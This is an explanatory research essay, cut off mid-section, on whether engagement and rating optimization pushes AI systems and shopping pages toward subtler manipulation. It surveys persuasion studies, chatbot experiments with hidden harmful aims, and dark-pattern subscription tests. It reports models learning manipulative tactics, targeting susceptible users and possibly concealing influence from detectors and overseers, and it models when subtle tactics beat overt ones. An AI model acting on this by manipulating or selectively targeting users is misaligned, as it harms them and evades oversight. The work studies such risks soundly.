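# Does users' ability to spot manipulation push optimized AI systems toward subtler influence?

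## The prediction and what it assumes

Companies tune many of the AI systems people use, such as video feeds, shopping assistants and chatbots, to increase minutes of use, sales or thumbs-up ratings. Some ways of increasing these numbers are manipulative. People who notice manipulation often resist it, and if their resistance lowers these numbers, the tuning could remove the tactics they notice and leave the ones they miss. The manipulation would then become subtler over time without anyone having asked for it.

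For example, some shopping sites hurry people with a countdown timer and the line "This deal expires in 15 minutes", but the offer still stands after the clock reaches zero. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan et al., 2020), an article on interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, cites a study that found deceptive timers on 140 shopping websites. A shopper who lets the clock run out sees that the deadline was false and may trust the shop less afterwards. The shop could instead put its most expensive coat at the top of the page, so that the other coats look cheap beside it. Few shoppers would wonder why it comes first or be annoyed by it. If the shop keeps whichever page earns more over a year, the timer will be at a disadvantage because it annoys more shoppers.

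### Where the tuning happens

Engagement optimization means choosing or training a system so that people use it more or for longer. Engineers at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, judge changes to their recommender by total time spent, actions such as saves and downloads, and the number of daily, weekly and monthly users, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

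One way to train for such a number is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come directly from users, as a click, a purchase or a thumbs-up. On the homepage of Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, a language model writes suggested searches, and *AIGQ* (2026) describes how its developers update it every day using rewards based on click rates. Nothing in that work suggests manipulation. Better suggestions would raise click rates, but tricks could too, and a click is recorded the same way in either case.

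An A/B test compares two versions of a product by showing each to a random group of users and measuring what they do. Taobao's developers ran one for thirty days and found that the new system raised attributed orders by 10.31% and seven-day retention by 3.73%. Platforms such as Facebook run thousands of these tests every day, according to Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Narayanan and colleagues think A/B testing was key to the spread of manipulative design, because psychology supplies only general principles. Theory doesn't specify how long a fake timer should run to make shoppers hurry without panicking, but developers can find out by running an experiment with a few lines of code. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, likewise suppose that such designs are multiplying because firms' tests have shown them to be profitable, though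 they can only infer this because the tests are secret.

Selection keeps the behaviours that score well and drops the rest. It can happen during training, but also when a company chooses between finished versions of a model. In its account of an April 2025 ChatGPT update, OpenAI describes testing candidate models on a small number of users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

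Designers also select for subtlety by hand. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) used a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim to test an interface that warns users about manipulation. The 12 pilot participants often saw through the bot unaided, so the researchers made it subtler for the main study. Their reason was scientific, since a warning adds little when the manipulation is obvious, but a company with worse motives could follow the same process.

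Outside the company, users choose between products, and a product that drives people away may lose its market. Ratings, A/B tests and competition capture different reactions. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds. A month-long A/B test misses a user who quits in the sixth month. Competition reflects that loss slowly, and the company may never learn which tactic caused it.

### What counts as manipulation

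*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition that nearly settles the question. It defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. If manipulation is hidden influence, a tactic stops being manipulation as soon as its target recognizes it. All successful manipulation would then be unnoticed by definition, and an experiment could only measure how much of it there is.

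Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues against the view that manipulation must be hidden. He imagines a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride by asking what colleagues will think of the car. If the buyer spots the ploy, the hidden-influence view implies that no manipulation took place, so whether the salesman manipulates depends on how alert the buyer is. Klenk thinks it should depend on the salesman instead. The hidden-influence view also makes it easier to blame victims for not noticing.

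He adds cases in which noticing the influence doesn't help. In one, a woman who works in online marketing starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her lack of interest in children. Robert Noggle makes a similar point with more ordinary examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). He notes that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation.

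Some AI researchers lean the other way. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But coercion seems the wrong word for the baby advertisements. The paper cites a definition of coercion as reducing a person's acceptable options to one, which an advertisement doesn't do.

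A definition that leaves open whether the target recognizes the manipulation avoids the problem. Manipulation is then influence that bypasses a person's judgement and that the person would object to if they understood it. Users recognize manipulation when they notice that an influence attempt is under way and see it as manipulative. Most targets recognize an overt tactic, and few recognize a subtle one. *Recital 29* of the EU's AI Act similarly covers both techniques people are not conscious of and techniques they are aware of but cannot control or resist. Covertness may still be a useful warning sign. Franklin and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, call it a good proxy for manipulation but caution that relying on it can backfire.

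The definition requires somebody to judge what a user would object to, and asking users about a tactic they missed draws their attention to it. One workable substitute is to point the tactic out to some users and see whether they act differently.

### Selection without intent

Saying that systems "learn to manipulate" can suggest that they intend to, so it helps that Carroll and colleagues separate four things the word tends to combine. An incentive exists when a behaviour raises the reward a system receives in training. Intent exists when one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is the damage done, which is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about which changes in a person are bad.

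Selection requires only the incentive and some variation to act on. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an engagement-maximizing recommender that steers viewers into a long video series, which they keep watching mostly because they have already spent hours on it, not because they enjoy it. The recommender can learn to do this without any concept of sunk costs, using only a record in which people who started long series watched more.

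The same holds when humans do the selecting. Narayanan and colleagues describe a hypothetical test in which a search company shrinks the "Sponsored" label on its advertisements and clicks go up. A team that looked only at clicks would adopt the smaller label. The change works by making advertisements harder to recognize, even if nobody on the team meant to deceive anyone.

However, a system may not act on an incentive. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons, including limited data, too little training, and a search that finds a decent solution but not the best one.

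### The argument and its four conditions

The argument assumes that a system's outputs vary in how they influence users. Some apply strong pressure, others are gentle or take an unexpected approach, and users recognize some of these tactics more often than others. Users who recognize a tactic comply less, or they comply and later leave, complain or sue. These reactions lower the average score of the tactics users recognize. Selection keeps the tactics that score well, so after enough rounds, most of those left are ones that users miss.

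Four things must hold for this to work:

1. Recognition lowers the response, at once or later.
2. The loss reaches the optimized metric.
3. A subtle tactic keeps enough of its effect.
4. The optimizer can find that tactic.

Recognizing manipulation might weaken its effect through reactance (anger at a threat to one's freedom) and persuasion knowledge (what people believe about persuaders' motives and tricks), both of which psychologists have long studied. More recently, in the main study by Smith and colleagues, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden aim. Those who saw warnings shifted their beliefs towards that aim 78% less than those who did not. The warnings also explained the bot's hidden incentives and possible harms, so the figure probably overstates how much users' suspicion alone would reduce the shift.

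Whether the loss shows up in the metric depends on what the company measures and for how long. A loss that occurs after measurement ends cannot affect the selection. In its statement on the April 2025 update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

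The prediction assumes that a tactic still works when it is made subtler, but some tactics work because they are blunt. A countdown clock can't hurry users who don't notice it, and a hint of disappointment may move people less than an open guilt trip. If making a tactic subtler weakens it too much, optimization can still favor the blunt version, even though many users hate it.

An optimizer may not need a sophisticated search to find manipulative tactics. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated ratings, and randomly sampling replies was enough for the training to discover manipulative ones. This suggests that an optimizer can find manipulation, but the prediction also requires it to find a subtle form that works better than an available crude one.

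### A score for a tactic

A small formula shows how these conditions interact. Let r be the chance that a user recognizes a tactic. Let g be the gain to the metric when the user misses it, and h the gain when the user notices. Recognition may also bring a later loss c, as when the user quits or warns friends, and w is the share of that loss that the metric counts, from 0 to 1. The tactic's average score is:

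S = (1 − r)g + r(h − wc)

The term (1 − r)g covers users who miss the tactic, and r(h − wc) covers those who catch it. Here are two tactics with invented numbers:

| Tactic | r | g | h | c | S when w = 0 | S when w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Subtle | 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

If the metric leaves out the later loss, the overt tactic scores 8 and the subtle one 6.7. Half the users notice the overt tactic and respond less, but it is strong enough to stay ahead. If the metric counts the whole loss, the overt tactic falls to 2 and the subtle one to 5.5. They tie when 8 − 6w = 6.7 − 1.2w, which gives a w of about 0.27. With these numbers, a company that counts a little over a quarter of the later loss does better with the subtle tactic.

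So measuring backlash better can make things worse in one respect, because a firm that ignores backlash keeps using tactics people can see and complain about.

The subtle tactic can score higher even without later losses. Each extra unit of r lowers S by g − h + wc, and the g − h part of that drop is immediate, so detecting it requires no long-term measurement. If h is 0 for both tactics, meaning that anyone who notices refuses, the subtle tactic leads by 6.3 to 5 even when w is 0. The shrunken "Sponsored" label fits this pattern, since many people who recognize an advertisement never click on it. Narayanan and colleagues report that Google once made a change of this kind and withdrew it after a public backlash. If Google had considered only clicks, it would presumably have kept the change.

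The formula also gives a rough idea of how much weaker a subtle tactic can get and still come out ahead. When w is 1, halving the tactic's gains, to a g of 3.5 and an h of 2, still leaves it slightly ahead, 2.15 to 2. Near the tie point, a much smaller loss would put it behind.

The comparison leaves out the option of not manipulating. Suppose an honest page scores 6 whatever the value of w. It loses to both tactics when w is 0 and beats both when w is 1. Counting backlash could therefore push a company towards honesty instead of subtle manipulation, and a case from Google's search advertising looks closer to that outcome.

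Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether people's willingness to click on advertisements changes with the advertisements they have seen. They gave two groups different treatments for months, then gave both groups the same one, so any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned. The effect on smartphones was strong, and Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile interface by about 50% over two years, with what the researchers describe as a positive business impact. In the formula's terms, Google raised w, which led it to show fewer advertisements. The parallel is loose, since an ordinary advertisement need not be manipulative and learning to ignore one isn't the same as feeling manipulated.

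Carroll and colleagues worry about the opposite result. Platforms have considered optimizing for long-term metrics, partly to reduce clickbait, but they point out that this gives a system room to influence users slowly over many interactions, which is harder to detect. Either outcome is possible, depending largely on whether an honest option outscores the best subtle tactic the optimizer can find, and that will vary by product.

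Also, r describes a single encounter. If a user has an independent 10% chance of catching a tactic each time, the chance of catching it at least once in ten encounters is about 65%. A subtle tactic can therefore become less effective with repeated use, in which case selection would have to keep producing new ones.

### Subtlety, targeting and concealment

People often confuse three outcomes that would each leave fewer users feeling manipulated. A system may start using subtler tactics, keep its crude tactics but use them on people who don't notice, or deliberately conceal what it is doing.

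Targeting lowers recognition even when the tactic stays the same. Suppose the overt tactic's r of 0.5 is an average over two equal groups: alert users, who catch it 90% of the time, and unsuspecting users, who catch it 10% of the time. With w at 1, the tactic scores −4.4 on the alert users and 8.4 on the unsuspecting ones. A system that can tell the groups apart does best to use the overt tactic on unsuspecting users and the subtle one on alert users. If the subtle tactic is equally hard for both groups to spot, this averages 6.95, compared with 5.5 for using the subtle tactic on everyone. Williams and colleagues found that models could learn to single out susceptible users even when these made up 2% of the simulated population.

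The difference matters for inspecting such a system because a reviewer who reads the unsuspecting users' conversations would probably spot a crude tactic at once. The hard part is finding those conversations. A reviewer may miss a subtle tactic even when reading the right conversation.

Deliberate concealment is a stronger claim than either, because it requires intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Selection alone may produce messages that escape notice, so to show concealment, an investigator would need evidence that the system takes account of what users or overseers can see. One approach Carroll and colleagues discuss is to change the system's circumstances and watch whether it adapts to keep its influence. An investigator could apply this to concealment by telling a model that users will see its instructions and checking whether it switches tactics before further training could teach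 it to.

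## What people do when they recognize persuasion

For about sixty years psychologists have studied whether people respond less to persuasion once they recognize it, mostly in advertising, health campaigns and politics. In their theories, people might respond less because they dislike being pushed and because knowing how persuaders work changes how they read a persuader's messages.

### Reactance

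Psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that when something threatens a person's freedom, they feel a motive to restore it. A freedom here is anything the person believes they may do, choose or think. They may do what someone told them not to do, come to want it more, or turn against whoever made the threat. The motive is stronger when the freedom matters more or the threat is larger. For example, a traveller who was half inclined to buy insurance may refuse it once a chatbot insists, because refusing shows that the choice is still theirs.

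Holding an opinion is also a freedom in this sense. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) applies the theory to campaigning. It predicts that people will judge an encounter more harshly when they see an explicit attempt to change their minds, especially on issues they care about.

For decades researchers inferred reactance from people's later behavior, which made the theory hard to test. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a direct measure. They had students read health messages in forceful or mild wording, say how angry the messages made them, and write down their thoughts. The researchers then counted the thoughts that argued against the message. Anger and counter-arguing were so closely linked that Dillard and Shen treated them as two signs of one state. Stephen Rains pooled 20 reactance studies in 2013 and also found that this combined account fit the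 data best. Researchers now apply it to chatbots. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), for example, studies a trade-off between avoiding reactance and keeping people engaged when a chatbot gives feedback.

Feeling pushed is different from recognizing manipulation, though. A doctor who orders a patient to stop smoking may provoke reactance without manipulating anyone, while a salesman's flattery may provoke none. If only reactance lowered a system's score, optimization would remove forceful wording from both honest and manipulative messages, and pleasant manipulation would remain even if users spotted it.

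### Persuasion knowledge

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, began by observing that theories of persuasion had ignored what the targets know. In their model, people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them, and they use this knowledge to judge both the product and the seller. People can cope with a tactic without resisting it. For example, a shopper who knows that a shop discounts coats every January can wait for the sale.

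The most relevant part of the model here is what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* illustrates it with a restaurant whose page on Yelp, a review site, shows no hygiene inspection grade. A diner who has never thought about why a business might leave something out takes the missing grade for an oversight or a glitch, while one who has may take it as a sign that the restaurant is hiding a bad grade. The two diners interpret the same page differently, and this difference doesn't require anger or a loss of freedom.

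*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review, describes research arguing that people generalize from one bad experience to beliefs such as "all advertising is untruthful". This matters for selection because a firm that teaches people this lesson bears only part of the harm. Its honest competitors bear some of it too, and the firm's own numbers don't include their share.

People who know about persuasion tactics don't always use that knowledge. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) compared customers receiving a sales pitch with observers watching one. They also varied how obvious the salesperson's ulterior motive was, for instance by having the salesperson flatter the customer either before the purchase, when the motive is fairly obvious, or after it. When the motive was obvious, customers and observers both thought less of the salesperson.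 When it was less obvious, customers, who were occupied with the conversation, thought the salesperson was more sincere than observers did.

Someone asking a chatbot for advice is in the customer's position. They are thinking about their money or their marriage, and may not think of a motive the chatbot could have for persuading them. A reviewer who reads the transcript afterwards is closer to the observer and would probably catch more. A company that asks its own staff how noticeable a tactic is could therefore overestimate how many users notice it.

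People also differ in how watchful they are. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people concerned mainly with avoiding losses and those concerned mainly with making gains. The two groups judged a brand alike when the manipulative intent was very obvious and when nothing hinted at it. Their judgements differed only between these extremes, and the gain-minded people reacted like the others once the researchers had primed them to be suspicious. So there may be a middle range of tactics that some people catch and others miss, where targeting would help a manipulator.

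Knowing about a tactic can even help the persuader. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge made people find a seller more credible. For example, a buyer who asks why a shop offers a money-back guarantee may conclude that the shop is confident in its goods. Recognizing persuasion therefore shouldn't count as recognizing manipulation, and many experiments measure only whether people recognize persuasion.

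### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, mostly find effects in the direction the theory predicts. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) reports that in most studies persuasion knowledge leads people to cope more actively with persuasion attempts and to judge marketers less favourably, though results vary considerably.

Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, give sizes. They combined 61 papers using 57 separate data sets on what happens when a label tells people that, say, a blog post or a scene in a television programme is paid advertising. Every study compared people who got a label with people who didn't. The average correlations between the label and people's responses were as follows:

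| Response | Average correlation with disclosure | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 | Yes |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.257 | Yes |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.110 | Yes |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.132 | Yes |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.108 | Yes |
| Intention to buy or otherwise act | −0.023 | No |

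These effects are small. A correlation of −0.108 means that the label accounts for a little over 1% of the variation in how people feel about the brand. The last row is the biggest problem for the prediction, because a shop that tunes its pages on sales doesn't care whether customers think less of the brand as long as they buy. That row draws on 66 estimates from 19 data sets, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the result.

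The averages may understate what recognition does. A label works only on people who notice it and didn't already know what it told them, and the first two rows suggest that labels changed many people's understanding only slightly. Eisend and colleagues also fitted a model of the steps between seeing a label and forming an attitude to the brand. Recognizing that something was an advertisement had almost no effect on that attitude. Understanding that it was meant to persuade had a total effect of −0.326, about three times the effect of the label itself. Nobody randomized that understanding, so part of the link could arise because people who already dislike a brand are quicker to see its motives.

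The results vary widely around the averages, and some of that variation follows the timing of the label. Labels that appeared after the content had an average correlation of −0.348 with brand attitude, compared with −0.048 for the rest. The gap was wider for credibility, at −0.423 against −0.014. One plausible reason is that people who see a late label realize they have already mistaken an advertisement for something else. If so, a user who works out a trick afterwards may react more strongly than one who recognizes it beforehand, and a test that ends at the purchase would miss that reaction.

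Labels helped adults recognize advertising, with a correlation of 0.300, but did almost nothing for children and adolescents, at 0.019. In a single experiment, *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* likewise found that neither a three-second nor a six-second notice significantly improved teenagers' understanding that a programme contained advertising. A product with many young users could keep using fairly crude tactics because few of its users would recognize them, even with labels.

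Eisend and colleagues also found that sponsorship labels now damage brand attitudes less than they used to, while the labels' effect on persuasion knowledge has held steady. People may be growing used to sponsorship. Recognition could then stay common while harming the persuader less and less, and the pressure towards subtlety would fade.

Most research treats persuasion knowledge as something people already have when they encounter persuasion. *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2022) instead examines how it depends on what marketers do, using 140 papers with 162 data sets. Consumers' persuasion knowledge first rose with advertising spending, then fell as spending increased further. People may learn from practice, which would explain the rise. The fall might mean that people surrounded by advertising stop examining it, but the spending data can't confirm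 this. The result is evidence against the idea that users exposed to more and more persuasion will keep getting better at spotting it. Because it concerns only the amount of advertising, it doesn't show whether advertisers switched to less noticeable tactics as their audience learned.

Research on advertising also provides only limited evidence about chatbots. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) credit the field with establishing effects that apply to traditional advertising, but call for more theory to explain them and for research in other settings.

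### Warnings, nudges and labels

In forewarning studies, researchers tell people that a persuasive message is coming. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* cites work from 1979 and 1998 showing that such warnings reduce both persuasion and people's willingness to engage. Smith and colleagues, who built the chatbot warning system DISARM, cite a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that covers forewarning together with inoculation, in which people first practise on a weakened form of the argument. The meta-analysis found that these methods increased resistance by roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is moderate and larger than the typical effect of a sponsorship label.

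Warnings sometimes backfire. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn found that people warned about a message on a subject they cared little about could move towards its position before hearing it. One explanation is that they changed their views early to avoid looking gullible if the message later persuaded them. Smith and colleagues cite other work in which people who were told of an adviser's bias still gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. For example, a patient whose doctor admits to earning a fee from a treatment may feel that refusing it would be an accusation.

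Nudges can influence people who know about them. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by ticking one box in advance. In an experiment published in 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default answer. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand and told others afterwards, then let them change their answers. The default kept its influence in both groups, perhaps because people were content to accept it or because thinking the question through was too much work. Designers have no reason to hide a tactic if disclosing it doesn't weaken it.

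Some forms of influence depend on going unnoticed. For example, asking people whether they intend to buy something can make them more likely to buy it, but the effect weakens when they learn that the question may be meant to persuade them. Whether recognizing a tactic weakens the response seems to depend on how the tactic works, so if a product uses many tactics, optimization could push only some of them towards subtlety.

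Labels that identify a message as written by AI have mostly failed to reduce its influence. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 UK adults in the week before that date. Each participant gave their view on one of 60 policy issues, talked with a chatbot that argued for a set position, and gave their view again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal its aim.

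The views of a group that saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The views of a second group, which saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, moved 13.1 points. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points either way. This fits earlier work that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Boissin and colleagues found that dialogues worked about equally well whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

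The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their views moved only 6.3 points. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative, felt colder towards the chatbot and argued back more. They weren't significantly angrier, and average anger stayed below 2 on a 7-point scale in every group. If reactance is anger plus counter-arguing, they showed only the counter-arguing. The result looks more like a change of meaning, in which people examine the arguments harder once they know why the chatbot is making them.

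Even so, half the effect survived full disclosure. Some of the chatbot's arguments may have been good, and people can reasonably be persuaded by a good argument from someone with an agenda. Studies that measure only how much people's views change can't distinguish this from manipulation that keeps working after people learn of it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that shoppers also largely stuck with sponsored products they had picked with a chatbot's help, even after learning how it had influenced them.

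After the two exchanges that everyone had to complete, the people who saw the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label, 3.4 against 3.0, and spent longer in the conversation. Arguing takes time, so a company that scored this chatbot on minutes of use would have recorded their suspicion as an improvement. Anger can similarly prolong a chat with a companion app. However, participants had agreed to take part, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot altogether.

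Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. In a real campaign, this backlash would probably come long after the conversation that caused it.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) found a weaker version of the same split with a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's bodily signals. When the researchers revealed this, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the effect on their attitudes was less clear. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the lower ratings.

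### Showing people the tactics as they happen

The DISARM experiment of October 2026 went further than telling people about a chatbot's aim by pointing out its tactics one by one. Smith and colleagues had participants rate how true they thought various statements were, from 0 to 100, and then pick a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden, harmful aim connected to the question. For example, it might steer someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. After seven to ten messages, participants rated the statement again.

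About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the kind of pressure used in that reply. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative wording and showed the name of the tactic, how it might work on the reader and the hidden aim it could serve.

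People with the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 points for people without them. Allowing for differences between topics, the gap was about 12 points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 16). Individual reactions varied widely within both groups. The warnings also lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 on a 7-point scale. They had less effect on people's plans to act on the advice, so some people seem to have distrusted the chatbot and still meant to follow it.

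The warned users showed little of this in what they wrote. In about 40% of their 1,927 messages, they carried on the conversation without resisting. They disputed the substance of the advice in 28%, challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%, and were openly hostile in 0.7%. Users who pushed back more tended to change their beliefs less, but the researchers didn't control who pushed back, and people who were harder to persuade may simply have argued more.

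Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming the tactic it would use, and the interface took its warning labels from that plan. No real product would give warnings this advantage. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on a sample of 100 replies, and an automated classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. The experiment also measured beliefs in a single session, with a minimum number of messages, so it can't show whether people would have left or acted differently a week later. And because everyone in the warned group got the notice, tags and explanations together, it can't show which of them was responsible for the effect.

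After the researchers told both groups about the manipulation, people trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start, whether or not they had seen warnings during the chat. Some of the harm from one manipulative chatbot would therefore fall on other companies' products, as happens with untruthful advertising.

DISARM's chatbot came from an earlier study, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), which recorded conversations between 1,035 people and chatbots with helpful, harmful or no hidden aims. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, then compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Higher scores didn't go with larger changes in belief.

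This is some evidence that a tactic can become less conspicuous without becoming less effective. An experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Shen and colleagues describe, also suggests this. Chatbots with only a hidden aim steered people's decisions nearly as well as chatbots that also had explicit psychological strategies. But an automated detector isn't a user, and given how badly the classifier in the DISARM study performed, a poor detector could also produce scores unrelated to belief change.

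The two chatbot experiments give a rough idea of how much weaker a subtle tactic can be than an overt one and still have more effect on average. Suppose half of users recognize the overt tactic, a tenth recognize the subtle one, and there are no later losses. If recognition halves a tactic's effect, as revealing the instructions did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the overt tactic keeps 75% of its full effect on average and the subtle one keeps 95%. The subtle tactic then has the larger average effect if it starts out less than about 21% weaker. If recognition removes 78% of the effect, as the DISARM warnings did, that limit rises to about 34%. If recognition changes nothing, which is close to the average for purchase intentions in the sponsorship studies, a subtle tactic that starts out weaker has less effect than the overt one.

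The calculation assumes that everyone who got a warning recognized the manipulation and that nobody else did. Both assumptions are too strong. Some unwarned users surely suspected something. One participant in the DISARM pilot described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

### A fixed message and a persuader that adapts

In nearly all of this research, the persuader's approach is fixed. Researchers write a message or instruct a chatbot, change what the targets know, and measure the difference. Good experiments require a fixed approach. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not tell their chatbot which disclosure a participant had seen, because a chatbot that changed its approach for warned participants would have spoiled the comparison. DISARM's chatbot did vary its behaviour a little, dropping any tactic after three uses and backing off when a user resisted, but it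 was following instructions and was not rewarded for finding an approach that worked better.

The prediction is about how the persuader responds when people recognize persuasion. If a campaign learned that disclosure halves its effect, it could give up on chatbots, argue openly and accept the smaller effect, look for people who don't read disclosures, or find arguments that don't look like persuasion. Only the last makes its tactics subtler. An experiment with a fixed message can measure how much influence the campaign loses when people recognize the persuasion, but the campaign's choice among these responses depends on what each would cost and whether it can find a more effective tactic.

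The evidence is therefore stronger for some of the four conditions than for others. The first condition is that people respond less to persuasion when they recognize it. The evidence supports this fairly well for beliefs and opinions of the persuader, but poorly for purchases and for nudges such as defaults. The support is strongest when people learn the persuader's aim, and there is little when they learn only that a message is an advertisement or comes from an AI.

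These experiments barely test the second condition, that the loss reaches the optimized metric, because they end within a session and have no metric that a company is trying to raise. Suspicious users sent extra messages, which suggests that a loss of influence can even appear as a gain in engagement. The studies offer mostly hints about the third condition, that a subtle tactic keeps enough of its effect, because most did not compare more and less noticeable versions of the same tactic while measuring how many people detected each. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* did, and shoppers detected the chatbot's persuasion less often when the chatbot was told to hide it.

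None of this research tests the fourth condition, that the optimizer can find such a tactic. Testing it would take a persuader that revises its approach over many rounds. Researchers could run one version against people who can see its aim and another against people who can't, then show new users the surviving tactics to find out which are harder to spot.

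## Subscription pages: a controlled test and the Amazon Prime case

A company that sells subscriptions can count the sign-ups from a new page within hours, but cancellations, refunds and fines may take years. Its sign-up pages are therefore a good place to check whether lost goodwill affects the metric. Two legal scholars, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, measured both sign-ups and annoyance for three versions of the same offer. A later lawsuit against Amazon revealed what its managers allegedly did when clearer pages reduced subscriptions.

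### Three versions of one offer

In the first of two experiments in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, 1,963 US adults took what they thought was a survey about privacy. After about ten minutes of questions, the researchers told them that they had a heightened concern about privacy and had been identified from their IP address, phone number and other details. The researchers also claimed to have signed them up for a data protection plan with the country's largest identity-theft protection company. The plan would be free at first, then have a monthly fee, and they could cancel at any time. At the end, the researchers explained that the plan was fake.

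Chance decided how hard it was to refuse. People in the control group could simply accept or decline.

The mild version had no button for declining. Its first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", already ticked, and "Other options". People who chose "Other options" then had to say either that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, or that they had reviewed their options and wanted the protection.

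The aggressive version began with the same two screens. Anyone who refused on the second then saw up to three more, each of which gave information about identity theft and made them wait ten seconds. People who kept refusing were asked to confirm their decision. If they clicked "No, cancel", the researchers counted them as having accepted. Those who clicked "Yes" still had to explain why they had declined.

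| Measure | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals | 11.3% | 25.4% | 37.2% |
| Dropped out | n/a | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Average mood (7-point scale, higher is worse) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 is perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mild screens more than doubled acceptance and annoyed hardly anyone. The aggressive screens more than tripled acceptance, but one person in nine left and anger doubled.

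The bad mood came entirely from people who refused the plan. Among those who accepted it, the pressure affected neither their mood nor their interest in taking part in another study, which is a rough stand-in for repeat business. This is partly because people who accepted on the first aggressive screen never saw the delays, while those determined to refuse had to sit through all of them. People who dislike pressure may also be more likely to refuse. Whatever the reason, a company that surveyed only its new subscribers would have missed the anger.

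### What lost goodwill would have to be worth

If a company counts only sign-ups, the aggressive version does better than the mild one. It brings in about 12 more sign-ups per 100 visitors, even when every drop-out is counted as a refusal.

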